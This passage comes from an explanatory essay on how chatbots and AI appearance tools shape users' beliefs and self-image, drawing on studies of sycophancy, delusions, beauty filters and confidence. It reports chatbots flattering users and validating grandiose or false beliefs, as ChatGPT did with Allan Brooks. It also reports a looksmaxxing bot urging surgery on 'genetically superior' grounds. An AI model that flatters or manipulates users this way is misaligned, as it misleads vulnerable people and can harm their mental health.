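The model shows that a user can be misled without reasoning badly, but it doesn't show that this happened to real users. The model's user starts out 50% confident and hears about the question only from the chatbot, whereas few people start out 50% confident that they have revolutionized mathematics. Someone who began with odds of one in a million would need 46 more favourable facts than unfavourable ones to reach 99%, and would hardly ever voice the belief at first. Real users probably reach such beliefs through smaller, more plausible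 ones, as when Brooks moved from an interesting remark about pi to a new kind of number. A chatbot can also tell them outright that they are right, and they may give its opinion far more weight than one small fact.

An experiment with ordinary people supports the central idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying more examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". When the examples were random, 29.5% of people found the rule. With the default GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses.

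### Whether chatbots cause delusions or amplify them

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Psychiatric patients in the 1910s believed that machines were controlling them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio and television. Many psychiatrists therefore think that technology shapes what a delusion is about without necessarily causing it. On this view, some of these users were already becoming ill, and might have come to believe they had a special mission even without a chatbot, for example from a radio broadcast.

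Mehta and colleagues suggest a position in between. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and whether they become a clinical problem depends mainly on how much they preoccupy and distress a person and how firmly the person believes them. A chatbot that will discuss an odd idea at any hour could make someone more preoccupied with it and more convinced of it, especially if they are already vulnerable. Their analysis is consistent with this, but it shows only that some messages tend to follow others. The decisive experiment would be unethical because it would mean trying to induce delusions. Moore was similarly careful when he told Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these episodes.

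In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 reports of harm, about half from the users themselves and half from people who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, of which 58 involved grandiose beliefs. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

Earlier vulnerability seems common but not universal among these users. Of the people reporting their own experience, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. The figure for all 185 reports, 32%, is probably too low because the questionnaire for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses.

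Brooks's case is hard to classify. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence, and he gave up his within an hour or so of getting a straight answer. He may have been less like a patient with a delusion than like the user Chandra and colleagues describe, who believes something false because her evidence is so one-sided. If many cases are like his, a history of mental illness would be a poor predictor of who is at risk.

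The studies of real users are also less independent than they look, because all of them drew on the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, where Brooks now works. People join such a group because something went badly wrong, so the studies can't show how often chatbot users develop delusions. None of them included a comparison group of unharmed users, so they also can't show how often chatbots tell other users that they are destined for greatness.

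### What this means for ordinary users

Nobody knows how common these cases are. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300, while Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. Dividing the first number by the second would give only a minimum, since most people who have such an experience probably never contact a support group.

The small average effects in the three-week trial of a flattering chatbot don't rule out rare, severe ones. If long use gave one person in 10,000 a grandiose belief, a trial of 1,364 people would most likely include no such case. The severe cases also don't show that ordinary users are slowly heading the same way. Most people ask a chatbot about many different things and hear from others in between, which interrupts the feedback in the model.

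A milder form of this could still affect someone like the bookkeeper. She might never think she is a genius, but if she mentions her hopes each time she asks about a story, she could hear true and favourable remarks for a year and overestimate her chances of being published. Asking the assistant whether it is being honest wouldn't help much, as Brooks found. She would learn more by pasting the story into a new conversation without saying who wrote it or what she hopes to hear, and even more by asking an editor.

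## Beauty filters and AI judgements of appearance

ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he was already the person he had hoped to be. A beauty filter does something similar with a picture. It finds a face in a photo or live video, smooths the skin, evens out the features and often slims the jaw, and the user sees the result at once.

A reader who compares herself with a model in a retouched magazine photograph can put the difference down to genes, lighting or a make-up artist. A beauty filter, however, shows her an improved version of her own face in her own bedroom. People tend to learn most from comparing themselves with someone similar, and the filtered image is more similar to her than any model is. The filter also lets her see her self-discrepancy, the gap between her actual and ideal selves, because it gives her a detailed picture of an ideal that she may only have imagined vaguely before.

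Beauty filters can make faces look much more attractive. *What is beautiful is still good* compared ratings of the same faces with and without a filter, and the median gain was one point on a seven-point scale of attractiveness. No face was rated less attractive with the filter, and faces that started with lower ratings gained more. The difference between how people look in the mirror and on screen is therefore probably greatest for those whom others find least attractive.

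*How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* (Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who retouch a photo by hand choose what to fix, whereas with a filter the changes are already set. A woman may start to think her nose is too wide only because the filter narrowed it. Little may remind her that the image is edited. TikTok's "Bold Glamour" filter, for example, stays in place even when a hand passes in front of the face (Pescott, 2023).

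### Eight studies and three explanations

*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviewed research on digital versions of people's own appearance. A search of two databases for work published between January 2021 and May 2026 found 517 unique records, but only eight studies met the review's criteria. The studies ranged from interviews with 18 people to surveys of several hundred, and covered cartoon avatars and virtual make-up as well as filters.

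The review identifies three ways an idealized image of themselves could make people anxious about their looks. It could widen the gap between how they look and how they would like to look (self-discrepancy). It could prompt them to compare their real face with the filtered one. Or it could encourage them to view their own body as an observer would (self-objectification). These are hard to separate in practice, since all three arguably apply to someone dragging a slider to shrink her chin.

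None of the eight studies directly measured positive body image, which includes appreciating and accepting one's body. This is more than the absence of dissatisfaction, since a person can dislike her teeth and still feel comfortable in her body. Studies that measure only anxiety and dissatisfaction can show, at best, that a filter did no harm. The review found some signs of benefit in other measures, but its evidence doesn't show whether any kind of filter helps people appreciate how they look.

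For two of the surveys in the review, Garg and colleagues (2026) questioned 468 people in India who used AI beauty filters on social media, 293 of them women, and then 312 users of the photo app BeautyPlus. According to Soman and colleagues, people who used filters more had a worse body image (β = 0.65), more fear that others would judge their looks badly (β = 0.39) and lower self-esteem about their appearance (β = 0.25). β is a standardized coefficient, so 0.65 means that someone whose filter use is one standard deviation above average is expected to have a body image 0.65 standard deviations worse, with the model's other variables held equal.

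These relationships are strong, but Garg and colleagues surveyed each person only once. They tested a model in which filter use leads to a worse body image and found that the answers fitted it. The answers might fit just as well if a worse body image leads to filter use. Their model starts with people's wish to match an ideal, which strongly predicted filter use (β = 0.54), and people with a strong wish to look different were probably already somewhat dissatisfied with their faces.

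The survey by Ozimek and colleagues has the same weakness but is useful because it covers overall self-esteem. It included 403 adults with Instagram accounts, mostly women and mostly students. Those who edited their photos more also objectified themselves more and compared their looks with other people's more often. In the researchers' model, both habits were linked to feeling less attractive, which was linked to lower self-esteem. The researchers acknowledge that feeling unattractive could also lead people to edit their photos.

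### Whether filters cause dissatisfaction or attract it

Writers on beauty filters often ignore the problem of telling whether filter use or the harm linked to it came first. PetaPixel's *Beauty Filters Make People Seem Less Intelligent in Photos, Study Reveals* (2024) quotes researchers who wrote that frequent filter use "has already been found to lead to anxiety and depression". A single survey can't show that filter use causes either. *Social media exposure and its association with acceptance of cosmetic surgery*, a survey of women in Jazan, Saudi Arabia, is more careful. Women who used photo-editing apps scored 5.33 points higher on a questionnaire about accepting cosmetic surgery, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether the app use or the acceptance came first.

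One way to make progress is to ask the same people twice. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 women aged 18 to 35, with six months between the two surveys. They measured anxiety about appearance and three kinds of behaviour, which were using beauty filters, looking up ways to improve one's appearance, and posting pictures to get likes and comments. For filters, the model amounts to two equations:

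later filter use = *a* × earlier filter use + *b* × earlier anxiety + error

later anxiety = *c* × earlier anxiety + *d* × earlier filter use + error

If anxiety leads women to use filters, *b* should be positive, because anxious women should end up using filters more than calmer women who started at the same level of use. If filters make women anxious, *d* should be positive. Both were positive for all three behaviours, with estimates of 0.28 to 0.39 for *b* and 0.38 to 0.50 for *d*. The data therefore fit a vicious circle in which anxious women use filters and become more anxious, and the path from behaviour to anxiety was at least as strong as the path from anxiety to behaviour.

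But the equations compare women with one another, so they don't show that any particular woman uses filters more after an anxious month. A woman who worries about everything might also spend more time on her phone, and both habits could grow without either causing the other. Ma and colleagues list this explanation, and also the possibility that heavy users of social media do more of everything there. Adjusting for the earlier scores helps only as far as one questionnaire captures how anxious a person usually is.

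*Uploading your best self* (2020) describes an experiment that tested whether dissatisfaction with their appearance leads women to edit their selfies more. In it, 130 women looked at Instagram pictures of either thin or average-sized women, then took a selfie and had ten minutes to edit it. The women who saw the thin pictures became less satisfied with their faces and bodies, as intended, but they didn't edit their selfies more than the other group did.

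Whether a woman edits her selfies may depend more on what other people do than on how she feels about her looks. In *I'll See Your Beautified Photo and Raise You* (Wolfe and Yakabovits, 2022), some women saw a page of edited photos and others saw unedited photos of the same people. The women who saw edited photos were more likely to edit their own selfie afterwards, although the page had not changed how attractive they felt. They seem to have been following a norm more than making up for feeling unattractive. Still, both experiments tested a few minutes of mild influence, and years of disliking one's appearance might have a different effect.

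In *Uploading your best self*, both groups of women became less satisfied with their faces after taking and editing a selfie, and those who edited more became more dissatisfied. But the women chose how much to edit, so those who noticed more faults may have both edited more and felt worse. To isolate the effect of an altered image, researchers need to assign who receives one.

### Experiments with people's own faces

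*“Selfie” harm* (Mills, Musto and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 110 female students in Toronto. One group took a single selfie and posted it unaltered to their own Facebook or Instagram profile. Another group could take several, retouch one with an app until they were satisfied, and post that. A control group read an article about travel. Before and after the task, the women marked how they felt on a line that the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The table shows the average changes.

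| Feeling | Untouched selfie | Retouched selfie | Travel article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically attractive | −6.5 | −6.0 | +1.9 |
| Confident | −15.9 | −7.4 | −5.1 |
| Anxious | +10.0 | +5.5 | −4.9 |

Women in both selfie groups felt less attractive than those who read the article, and retouching made almost no difference. The harm may therefore come from scrutinizing one's own face and posting it for friends to see, retouched or not. Retouching may even have reduced the women's loss of confidence (*p* = 0.06). But each selfie group had only 37 women, which may be too few to detect a real effect of retouching. An approximate 95% interval for its effect on feeling attractive runs from seven points worse to eight points better.

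These women did their own retouching. A later experiment by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz used an automatic filter. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) describes how 187 adults downloaded an app and joined one of three groups. The first group applied a face-slimming filter to their own faces, the second watched a video of someone else using it, and the third applied a filter to their own faces that changed only the colours.

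People who slimmed their own face compared themselves with the filtered image most and more often preferred it to their real appearance. They also had a stronger wish to lose weight, saw appearance as a more important part of who they were, and had harsher attitudes to fat people. Schroeder told PsyPost that she and her colleague call comparing oneself with one's own filtered image "social self-comparison".

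Soman and colleagues treat this experiment as their strongest causal evidence, but note that the researchers did not describe how they randomized participants. The group sizes are a reason for caution. The slimming group had 63 people, the video group had 79 and the colour group had 45. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, a split that uneven would happen only about one time in a hundred. The researchers excluded people who used filters they weren't supposed to. Someone given the dull colour filter may have been tempted to try a beautifying one, and excluding such people would leave a colour group with less interest in beauty filters than the others.

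The video group also differed from the slimming group because its members saw another person's face and watched the filter instead of trying it themselves. Trying a filter may have more effect than watching a demonstration, whoever's face is on the screen. The results only partly support the self-discrepancy explanation. People's comparison of themselves with the filtered image helped explain their wish to lose weight and their self-objectification, but not the gap between their actual and ideal bodies. That may be because the filter slimmed only the face.

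Javornik and colleagues (2021) measured the gap more directly in a series of experiments that Soman and colleagues also review. Women saw themselves either in an ordinary mirror view or with virtual make-up on their faces. The researchers then calculated

gap = ideal attractiveness − actual attractiveness

from the women's own ratings. In the first experiment, the make-up widened the gap for women who had a high opinion of their looks, mainly because they rated their actual attractiveness lower. In the second, it narrowed the gap for women with a low opinion of their looks, because they lowered their ideal.

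A narrower gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a woman has a better opinion of herself. The women in the second experiment became easier to satisfy, which may be just as good for them, and Javornik and colleagues report that a smaller gap went with more self-compassion. But it would be premature to conclude that filters hurt confident women and help insecure ones, because the two experiments found their effects in different groups of women, and because women can buy and wear make-up but can't change the shape of their skull that way.

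### Altered images that do not idealize

The purpose of an altered image seems to matter. Caravelli and colleagues (2025) asked 340 American undergraduates how often they used TikTok filters that improve their appearance and how often they used "goofy" ones. Students who used either kind more often tended to be more concerned about their appearance. When the researchers accounted for both kinds in the same analysis, only the use of filters that improve appearance was still linked to this concern. People who use one kind tend to use the other, which would explain why the goofy filters looked harmful at first.

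In a 2022 survey by Javornik and colleagues of 536 British people who used Instagram face filters, those who used them to present an ideal self accepted themselves less (β = −0.27). Those who used them to show their true self, or to turn into something else, accepted themselves slightly more (β = 0.15 for both). The survey compared motives among people who all used filters, so it doesn't show that giving a self-critical person a playful filter would make them happier.

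Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry (2025) had 32 people play collaborative games over video calls, once with their real faces visible and once as Memoji, which are cartoon heads that copy the user's movements. Self-esteem was about one standard deviation higher with the Memoji (*d* = 1.05), a very large difference. Most participants said that their avatar showed their actual self rather than an ideal one. The result can seem more encouraging than it should, because the avatar may have helped by hiding the face. People on video calls usually have to look at themselves, and the women in Toronto felt worse after a few minutes with their own untouched faces.

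Soman and colleagues are also reassured by a study of 60 people who saw three-dimensional figures made from scans of their own bodies. People identified with these figures more than with generic ones and judged their weight more accurately, which is good evidence that a realistic double feels like oneself. However, the researchers measured body-shape concerns and self-esteem as possible influences on the participants' judgements, not as effects of seeing the figures, so the study is poor evidence that such a double is harmless.

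For *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?*, Zhang, Hao and Li (2026) interviewed 45 Chinese filter users and found that some retouched their pictures moderately, while others avoided unedited images of themselves or depended too much on filters. Avoidance could be especially damaging over time, because someone who seldom sees her unedited face loses the ordinary evidence that would correct the filtered image. A writer who shows her stories only to an AI assistant has a similar problem.

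### Asking a machine to rate a face

A chatbot can explicitly criticize a user's face, whereas a beauty filter only implies that it needs work. Al-Sibai, summarizing a Washington Post report for Futurism, describes women in their early thirties who asked ChatGPT to criticize their looks and were pleased with the results. One user said it "brings a level of objectivity you can’t get in real life." Osler predicted that people would trust a machine to be impartial in this way.

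Boys also ask AI to rate their faces. Behounek (2026), in *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?*, connects the practice with "looksmaxxing", an online trend that encourages teenagers, especially boys, to optimize their appearance. Some of the advice is about skincare, but some recommends growth hormones or "bone smashing", which means hitting the face to try to reshape its bones.

The best-documented tool was LooksmaxxingGPT, a custom version of ChatGPT that appeared among the top "Lifestyle" bots in OpenAI's store. It scored users' looks and suggested improvements, from make-up to plastic surgery. Vice's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You’ll Regret It* reported more than 700,000 conversations with it, citing Business Insider. The bot told one user that he could not compete with "genetically superior guys" without surgery. OpenAI later removed it, according to PC Gamer's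 *OpenAI removes incredibly grim, previously recommended chatbot suggesting invasive surgeries to men*.

A harsh judgement of a user's appearance can still be sycophantic if it only echoes the user's low opinion of himself. A boy who already thinks he is ugly and asks for brutal honesty has shown which answer he expects. If the chatbot agrees, it confirms his view of himself, which Swann's work suggests he will find more believable than a compliment.

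PsyPost reports a study in which Kramer, a researcher at the University of Lincoln, gave ChatGPT photographs from a research database and found that its judgements, including those of attractiveness, broadly agreed with those of human raters. This makes an AI's scores harder to dismiss, but agreement across a set of standard photographs with neutral expressions doesn't make one score for one badly lit selfie accurate. Even an accurate score would only predict what strangers think of a still picture, and would be little guide to how the person looks to friends who have seen them laugh.

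Researchers have only begun to test what such assessments do to people. Agrawal, Kondai and Vemuri (2025) compared self-objectification and self-esteem in 75 people who used an openly critical AI tool to assess their faces and 51 who used a more neutral one. This comparison can help test whether gentler wording solves the problem, as developers might hope. It can't show whether being assessed is itself harmful, because using even a neutral tool involves treating one's face as an object to inspect. Testing that would also require a group that receives no assessment, as Mills and colleagues had.

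Ratings may be most harmful to people with body dysmorphic disorder, a condition in which someone is preoccupied with a defect that others can hardly see. In an interview published by CU Anschutz, a University of Colorado medical campus, a clinician explains that these patients often ask relatives for reassurance and then discount it, dismissing a mother's "you look fine," for example, because she is their mother. Relatives eventually lose patience, which limits how often a person can ask. An assistant keeps answering, and its kind replies can feed the habit as easily as harsh ones.

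Blame is hard to assign in individual cases. A mother told Air Mail that her daughter became preoccupied with her looks after getting a phone at 12, and that the girl's self-esteem fell as she begged for contact lenses and talked about highlights. When the girl was 14, her mother found that she had been using an app to rate her attractiveness. The app may have made her unhappier, or she may have looked for it because she was already unhappy. The written rules discussed later should cover how an assistant responds to a 14-year-old who asks for a score.

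### Labels, age limits and defaults

The most familiar remedy is a label telling viewers that a picture has been retouched. But Gabriele (2022) observes that almost everyone already knows people filter and select their pictures, and the pressure to match them persists anyway. Most viewers therefore learn little from a label, and Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, warns that labels may even backfire by leading viewers to examine the picture more closely and become less satisfied with their own bodies.

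A label is even less useful to the person who applied the filter, since she already knows the image is altered. More general media education may not help much either. Ma and colleagues tested whether the link between women's fear of others' bad opinions and their use of filters and similar behaviour was weaker among those who were better at judging media critically. They found no reliable protective effect. For filters, the link was stronger among women with more media literacy, but this result was exploratory and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

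This lesson also applies to text assistants. A notice under the chat box that the assistant may flatter is a label too, and the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model could still be misled after such a warning. Even if the bookkeeper knows that a compliment is unreliable, she still doesn't know what a reliable opinion of her story would be.

Showing people the original may work better than telling them about the editing. In *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation*, researchers randomly assigned 265 women to see either idealized pictures or videos, or posts that showed idealized and unedited versions together. Body appreciation rose after the paired posts. These posts showed what the editing had changed and how ordinary the starting point was, but the women were looking at other people. A woman who sees edited and unedited versions of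 her own face might find the unedited one reassuringly normal, or she might study the difference, the comparison that seemed to cause problems in Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's experiment. An assistant that improves someone's description of herself could show every change next to her own wording, but researchers would have to test whether that reassures her.

Another approach is to set age limits, as TikTok did in late 2024 when it announced that it would stop teenagers from using beauty filters (PetaPixel). None of the eight studies in the review focused on teenagers, so the case for this is based more on caution than on direct evidence. Caution is reasonable while young people are still forming their opinion of themselves. But an age limit works only if the platform knows how old its users are, and Pescott notes that children below the usual minimum age of 13 use social media.

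Such a limit would be even harder to apply to a general assistant. TikTok can switch off a filter because it is a separate feature, but a teenager can ask an assistant to judge her appearance in many ways, such as by scoring it out of ten, listing the three things that most spoil her face, or choosing which of two photographs she should delete. OpenAI could remove LooksmaxxingGPT, but users can ask ordinary ChatGPT much the same questions. Developers therefore have to shape how the model answers all these kinds of requests, for users whose age it may not know.

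Soman and colleagues favour redesigning these tools over banning them, for example by having apps start from a setting that doesn't idealize the face. Users could still choose a slimmer jaw, but the app would not suggest that they needed one. None of the eight studies tested this, but it fits the evidence that idealizing images cause more trouble than playful ones, and it doesn't rely on warnings. The same approach would be easy to apply to text. If the bookkeeper asks an assistant to tidy up her author biography, it could correct the grammar and still describe her as a bookkeeper who writes stories, calling her a "luminous new voice" only if she asks for that.

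## Comparing oneself with a more capable machine

An assistant can affect how users see themselves without flattering or criticizing them. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a better ending to her story and gets one in ten seconds, with no comment on her talent. She can now compare it with her own. People who compare themselves with someone better usually rate their own ability lower afterwards, but that research is mostly about comparisons with other people, and she may not mind being worse than a machine.

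Research on this question looks contradictory because researchers have asked about different things. People have become more confident after seeing what they thought was a machine's work, less confident while writing with a chatbot, and too confident about how well they did with its help.

### Confidence after seeing a machine's work

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports seven main experiments and four supplementary ones, with 6,801 participants in total. In each main experiment, participants saw a short piece of work. The researchers told some that an AI had made it and others that another survey taker on the same website had. Participants then rated their ability to produce something better from 1 to 7.

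| Work shown | "An AI made it" | "A person made it" | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about an antidepressant | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing of a hand | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story about rain | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 | No significant difference |

The poem was actually by Robert Frost, and people were more likely to think they could improve on it if they thought a machine had written it.

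This confidence made people more willing to try the task but no better at it. After reading the story about rain, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written it were willing to write one of their own, compared with 14.5% of the others. In the caption experiment, everyone wrote a caption for the same cartoon, and those who had seen the "AI" caption rated their own as funnier than the others rated theirs (3.52 against 3.16). Three raters who didn't know which caption each person had seen found no difference between the groups. Teeny says in Waikar's *Knock, Knock. Who's There?* that seeing AI content gets people started but may not change the result.

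None of the main experiments included people who saw no work, so the AI label may have raised confidence, or the human label may have lowered it. Participants' answers about whether they could do better also depended on what they thought of the author, because people who think less of an author will expect the work to be easier to beat. Participants' ratings of their own captions are less open to this objection, and the effect on those ratings was only about half as large (*d* = 0.22).

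### Why people discount a machine's achievements

Reich and Teeny's explanation is that people see creativity as a human trait that depends on emotion and experience, so they assume an AI is generally bad at it, however good a particular poem may be. Participants rated the supposed AI as less able than a person at writing jokes, making art, writing poems and telling stories. They thought an AI and a person were about equally good at writing factual paragraphs, and the boost to confidence disappeared for that task. People may also mark down the work itself. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work, task meaning and effort decline* describes an experiment in which participants judged the same slogans more harshly when they were labelled as AI-made.

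The experiments ran between June 2024 and February 2025, and AI now outperforms experts on many tasks. If people's confidence depends on believing that machines are bad at creative work, it should fall as they stop believing it. In two supplementary experiments, with 800 people each, the researchers described a work's author as having more or less emotional depth or authenticity. People were less confident after seeing the work when its author was described as deeper or more authentic, and this was as true of an AI author as of a human one. So people can change their minds about what a machine is capable of. But using AI may not be enough to change them, since in the poem experiment, people who knew AI well were not significantly less confident than people who didn't.

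The quality of the work could also affect confidence more than the label did. In another experiment, participants saw either a weak caption or a good one, which a separate group had rated 2.58 and 4.75 out of 7 for funniness. The good caption lowered people's confidence by 1.40 points, while the AI label raised it by 0.42. If confidence falls steadily as captions get funnier, an AI caption would cancel the benefit of its label if it were about 0.65 points funnier than a person's (0.42 ÷ 1.40 × 2.17).

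Another reason to discount a machine's achievements is that it is too different from us for a comparison to matter, and this holds even as AI improves. Runners don't feel slow when a car passes them, because they aren't competing with cars. Reich and Teeny note that people compare themselves only with those they see as at least moderately similar, and a machine that writes a novel in a minute may come to seem less like a fellow writer. That would protect the bookkeeper's pride in a hobby, but it might not reassure someone who writes for a living, who can still lose work to the machine.

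### Confidence while writing with a chatbot

Unlike Reich and Teeny's participants, who only looked at finished work, those in *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) wrote with a chatbot. The 302 participants, all native English speakers, had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 available in a panel beside the text. Before each new request to GPT-4.1, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own (their self-efficacy) and how much they trusted the chatbot to support them.

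Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points with each exchange, while trust rose by 0.111. Participants averaged between four and five exchanges, so self-efficacy would fall by about half a point over an average session. But the changes were large for a minority of participants and small for most.

| Self-efficacy during the session | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Stayed within about a point of where it began | 56.6% |
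| Ended at least two points lower | 27.5% |
| Fell at least two points, then recovered | 10.9% |
| Ended at least two points higher | 4.0% |
| Rose at least two points, then fell back | 1.0% |

The three largest groups all began with self-efficacy of about 6 out of 7, so the people who lost confidence had not started with less. They asked the chatbot for more edits than people whose self-efficacy stayed stable, with requests such as "Can you refine this and polish it up?", and often asked for one edit after another. People who recovered asked for more reviews than those who didn't, with requests such as "This is what I have so far. What do you think?"

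People whose self-efficacy fell also used more of the chatbot's wording and ideas in their essays, and felt less like the author. The feeling of authorship was stronger among those whose self-efficacy recovered, and strongest among those whose self-efficacy stayed stable.

Park and colleagues suggest that people lost confidence because they kept comparing themselves with a chatbot that produced polished text faster than they could, which gave them constant evidence of its competence and little of their own. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure these comparisons, and one result doesn't fit this explanation well. Self-efficacy fell less among people who trusted the chatbot more, although they presumably had the highest opinion of its work. They may have seen it more as a helper than as a rival.

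The study also had no group that wrote without a chatbot, and people might lose some confidence halfway through any timed essay. The wording of the questions could have contributed too. The first question was about academic writing tasks in general, while the later ones were about this essay, so some people may have found the essay harder than they expected.

The study also cannot show that asking for edits lowers self-efficacy, because someone who has just decided that her paragraph is hopeless has good reason to ask the chatbot to fix it. The recovery group had only 33 people, too few to support a firm recommendation that everyone ask for reviews.

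### Copying, collaborating and owning the result

Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, because they told people how to use the AI. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, about 270 professionals did a writing task typical of their jobs. One group wrote on their own, another worked with an AI, and a third copied and pasted the AI's response. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

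After the first task, people who copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who wrote by hand, and their self-efficacy and sense that the work was meaningful were nearly 10% lower. People who collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those who wrote by hand. Those who copied rated their enjoyment and satisfaction up to 29% higher than those who wrote by hand. After the second task, however, people who had copied were 21% less satisfied with their work than those who had written by hand throughout.

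Their self-efficacy and sense of meaning were still lower after the second task, which Penn State takes as a sign that the damage is hard to undo. An experiment that lasted 20 to 30 minutes is too short to support that conclusion. One unaided task didn't restore people's confidence, but a week of ordinary work might.

The drop in ownership is harder to call damage, because people who pasted in a machine's answer were right to feel that it wasn't really theirs. The drop in self-efficacy is more troubling, because copying gave them no new evidence about whether they could write. Yin suggests that people who rely passively on AI see that it can do the task well and could replace them. Their lower ratings of their own ability may have reflected a fear of being replaced.

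Other research supports the finding on ownership. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 408 people in which completing a task with AI reduced their sense of ownership and meaning, though less among those who were satisfied with their jobs. *The convergence paradox* describes a "ghostwriter effect", in which people feel less ownership of text they produced with AI even when they formally claim authorship. Their sense of ownership returns as they contribute more to the work themselves.

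*From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* gives three sources of ownership: control over the work, close knowledge of it, and the time, effort or identity a person has put into it. Students who cannot explain a claim in their own essay lack at least the close knowledge. By this account, the bookkeeper could still feel the story was hers if she chose among the assistant's suggestions, rewrote them in her own voice and knew why each sentence was there.

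### Overestimating how well it went

People may also misjudge how well they did with an AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and then asked how many they thought they had solved. In the first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. On average they solved 12.98 but thought they had solved 16.50.

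The second study added a group that worked without AI, and promised participants a bonus for guessing their scores accurately.

| Group | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People with and without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. Those with ChatGPT got 3.6 more answers right than those without it, and their guesses of their own scores were 3.5 higher, so on average they accounted for its help about correctly. They were overconfident, but this comparison gives no evidence that AI caused this.

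The first study suggests otherwise. It had no unaided group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues used results from 3,543 people who had solved the same problems in earlier research. They fitted a model in which two equations describe each person:

chance of solving a problem = Φ(skill)

chance the person thinks they have = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

Φ, the normal curve's cumulative function, turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, so a skill of 0 means solving half the problems. Bias is a general tendency to guess too high. Noise above 1 means people's guesses follow their real skill only loosely. The model's middle estimates were a bias of 0.45 and noise of 1.01 with AI, and a bias of 0.23 and noise of 1.78 without it. The table shows what those estimates imply for three imaginary people.

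| Problems actually solved | Guess with AI | Guess without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 29% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% | 55% |
| 84% | 92% | 76% |

Without AI, the weakest of the three people overestimates their own performance and the strongest underestimates it, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, all three overestimate it. If the model is right, AI makes average and strong performers more overconfident, but the second study found no such difference on average.

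The second study's comparison is probably better because the researchers recruited both groups from the same website and promised them the same bonus. It is still imperfect because they excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only 5 of the 250 who worked with it.

It is also unclear how much of the overestimate came from participants' views of their own ability. Much of it may have come from trusting ChatGPT's answers too much. After the first study, participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.74 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65. People with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their own scores slightly more (*r* = 0.21).

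Using ChatGPT barely changed how participants saw their unaided ability. When asked before the task, they expected to solve 11.64 problems without AI, and afterwards they expected to solve 11.61.

People who practise a skill with AI can also misjudge how well they have learned it. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better on maths problems with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in an exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that students who practised with unrestricted access didn't recognize the decline. One reason may be that quick, fluent answers make a task feel easy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that such answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their own understanding.

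### Being good at it, having done it, and doing it alone

The results conflict less if we separate three judgements that are all called "confidence". "I am good at this" is about a lasting ability, "I did this" is about who deserves credit for one piece of work, and "I could do this alone" is a prediction about working without the assistant.

Reich and Teeny mainly asked people to rate themselves, and the ratings were higher after people saw an AI's creative work than after they saw a person's. People felt less ownership of their writing when they copied from a chatbot or used more of its text. People's confidence in themselves fell while they wrote with a chatbot or after they copied from one, didn't change after the logic problems, and was too high after they practised maths. The participants who guessed their scores with ChatGPT were judging how well they and the machine had done together,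 which is not quite the same as any of these judgements.

The bookkeeper could believe she has more imagination than any machine, feel that the finished story isn't really hers, and doubt that she could write another without help. People do seem to make these judgements separately. *Am I Still Creative?* (Faiella, Zielińska and Karwowski, 2025) surveyed 273 people, who thought of themselves as more creative in general than when using AI. According to PsyPost's *Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?*, those with more practice at using AI for creative work felt more creative when using it.

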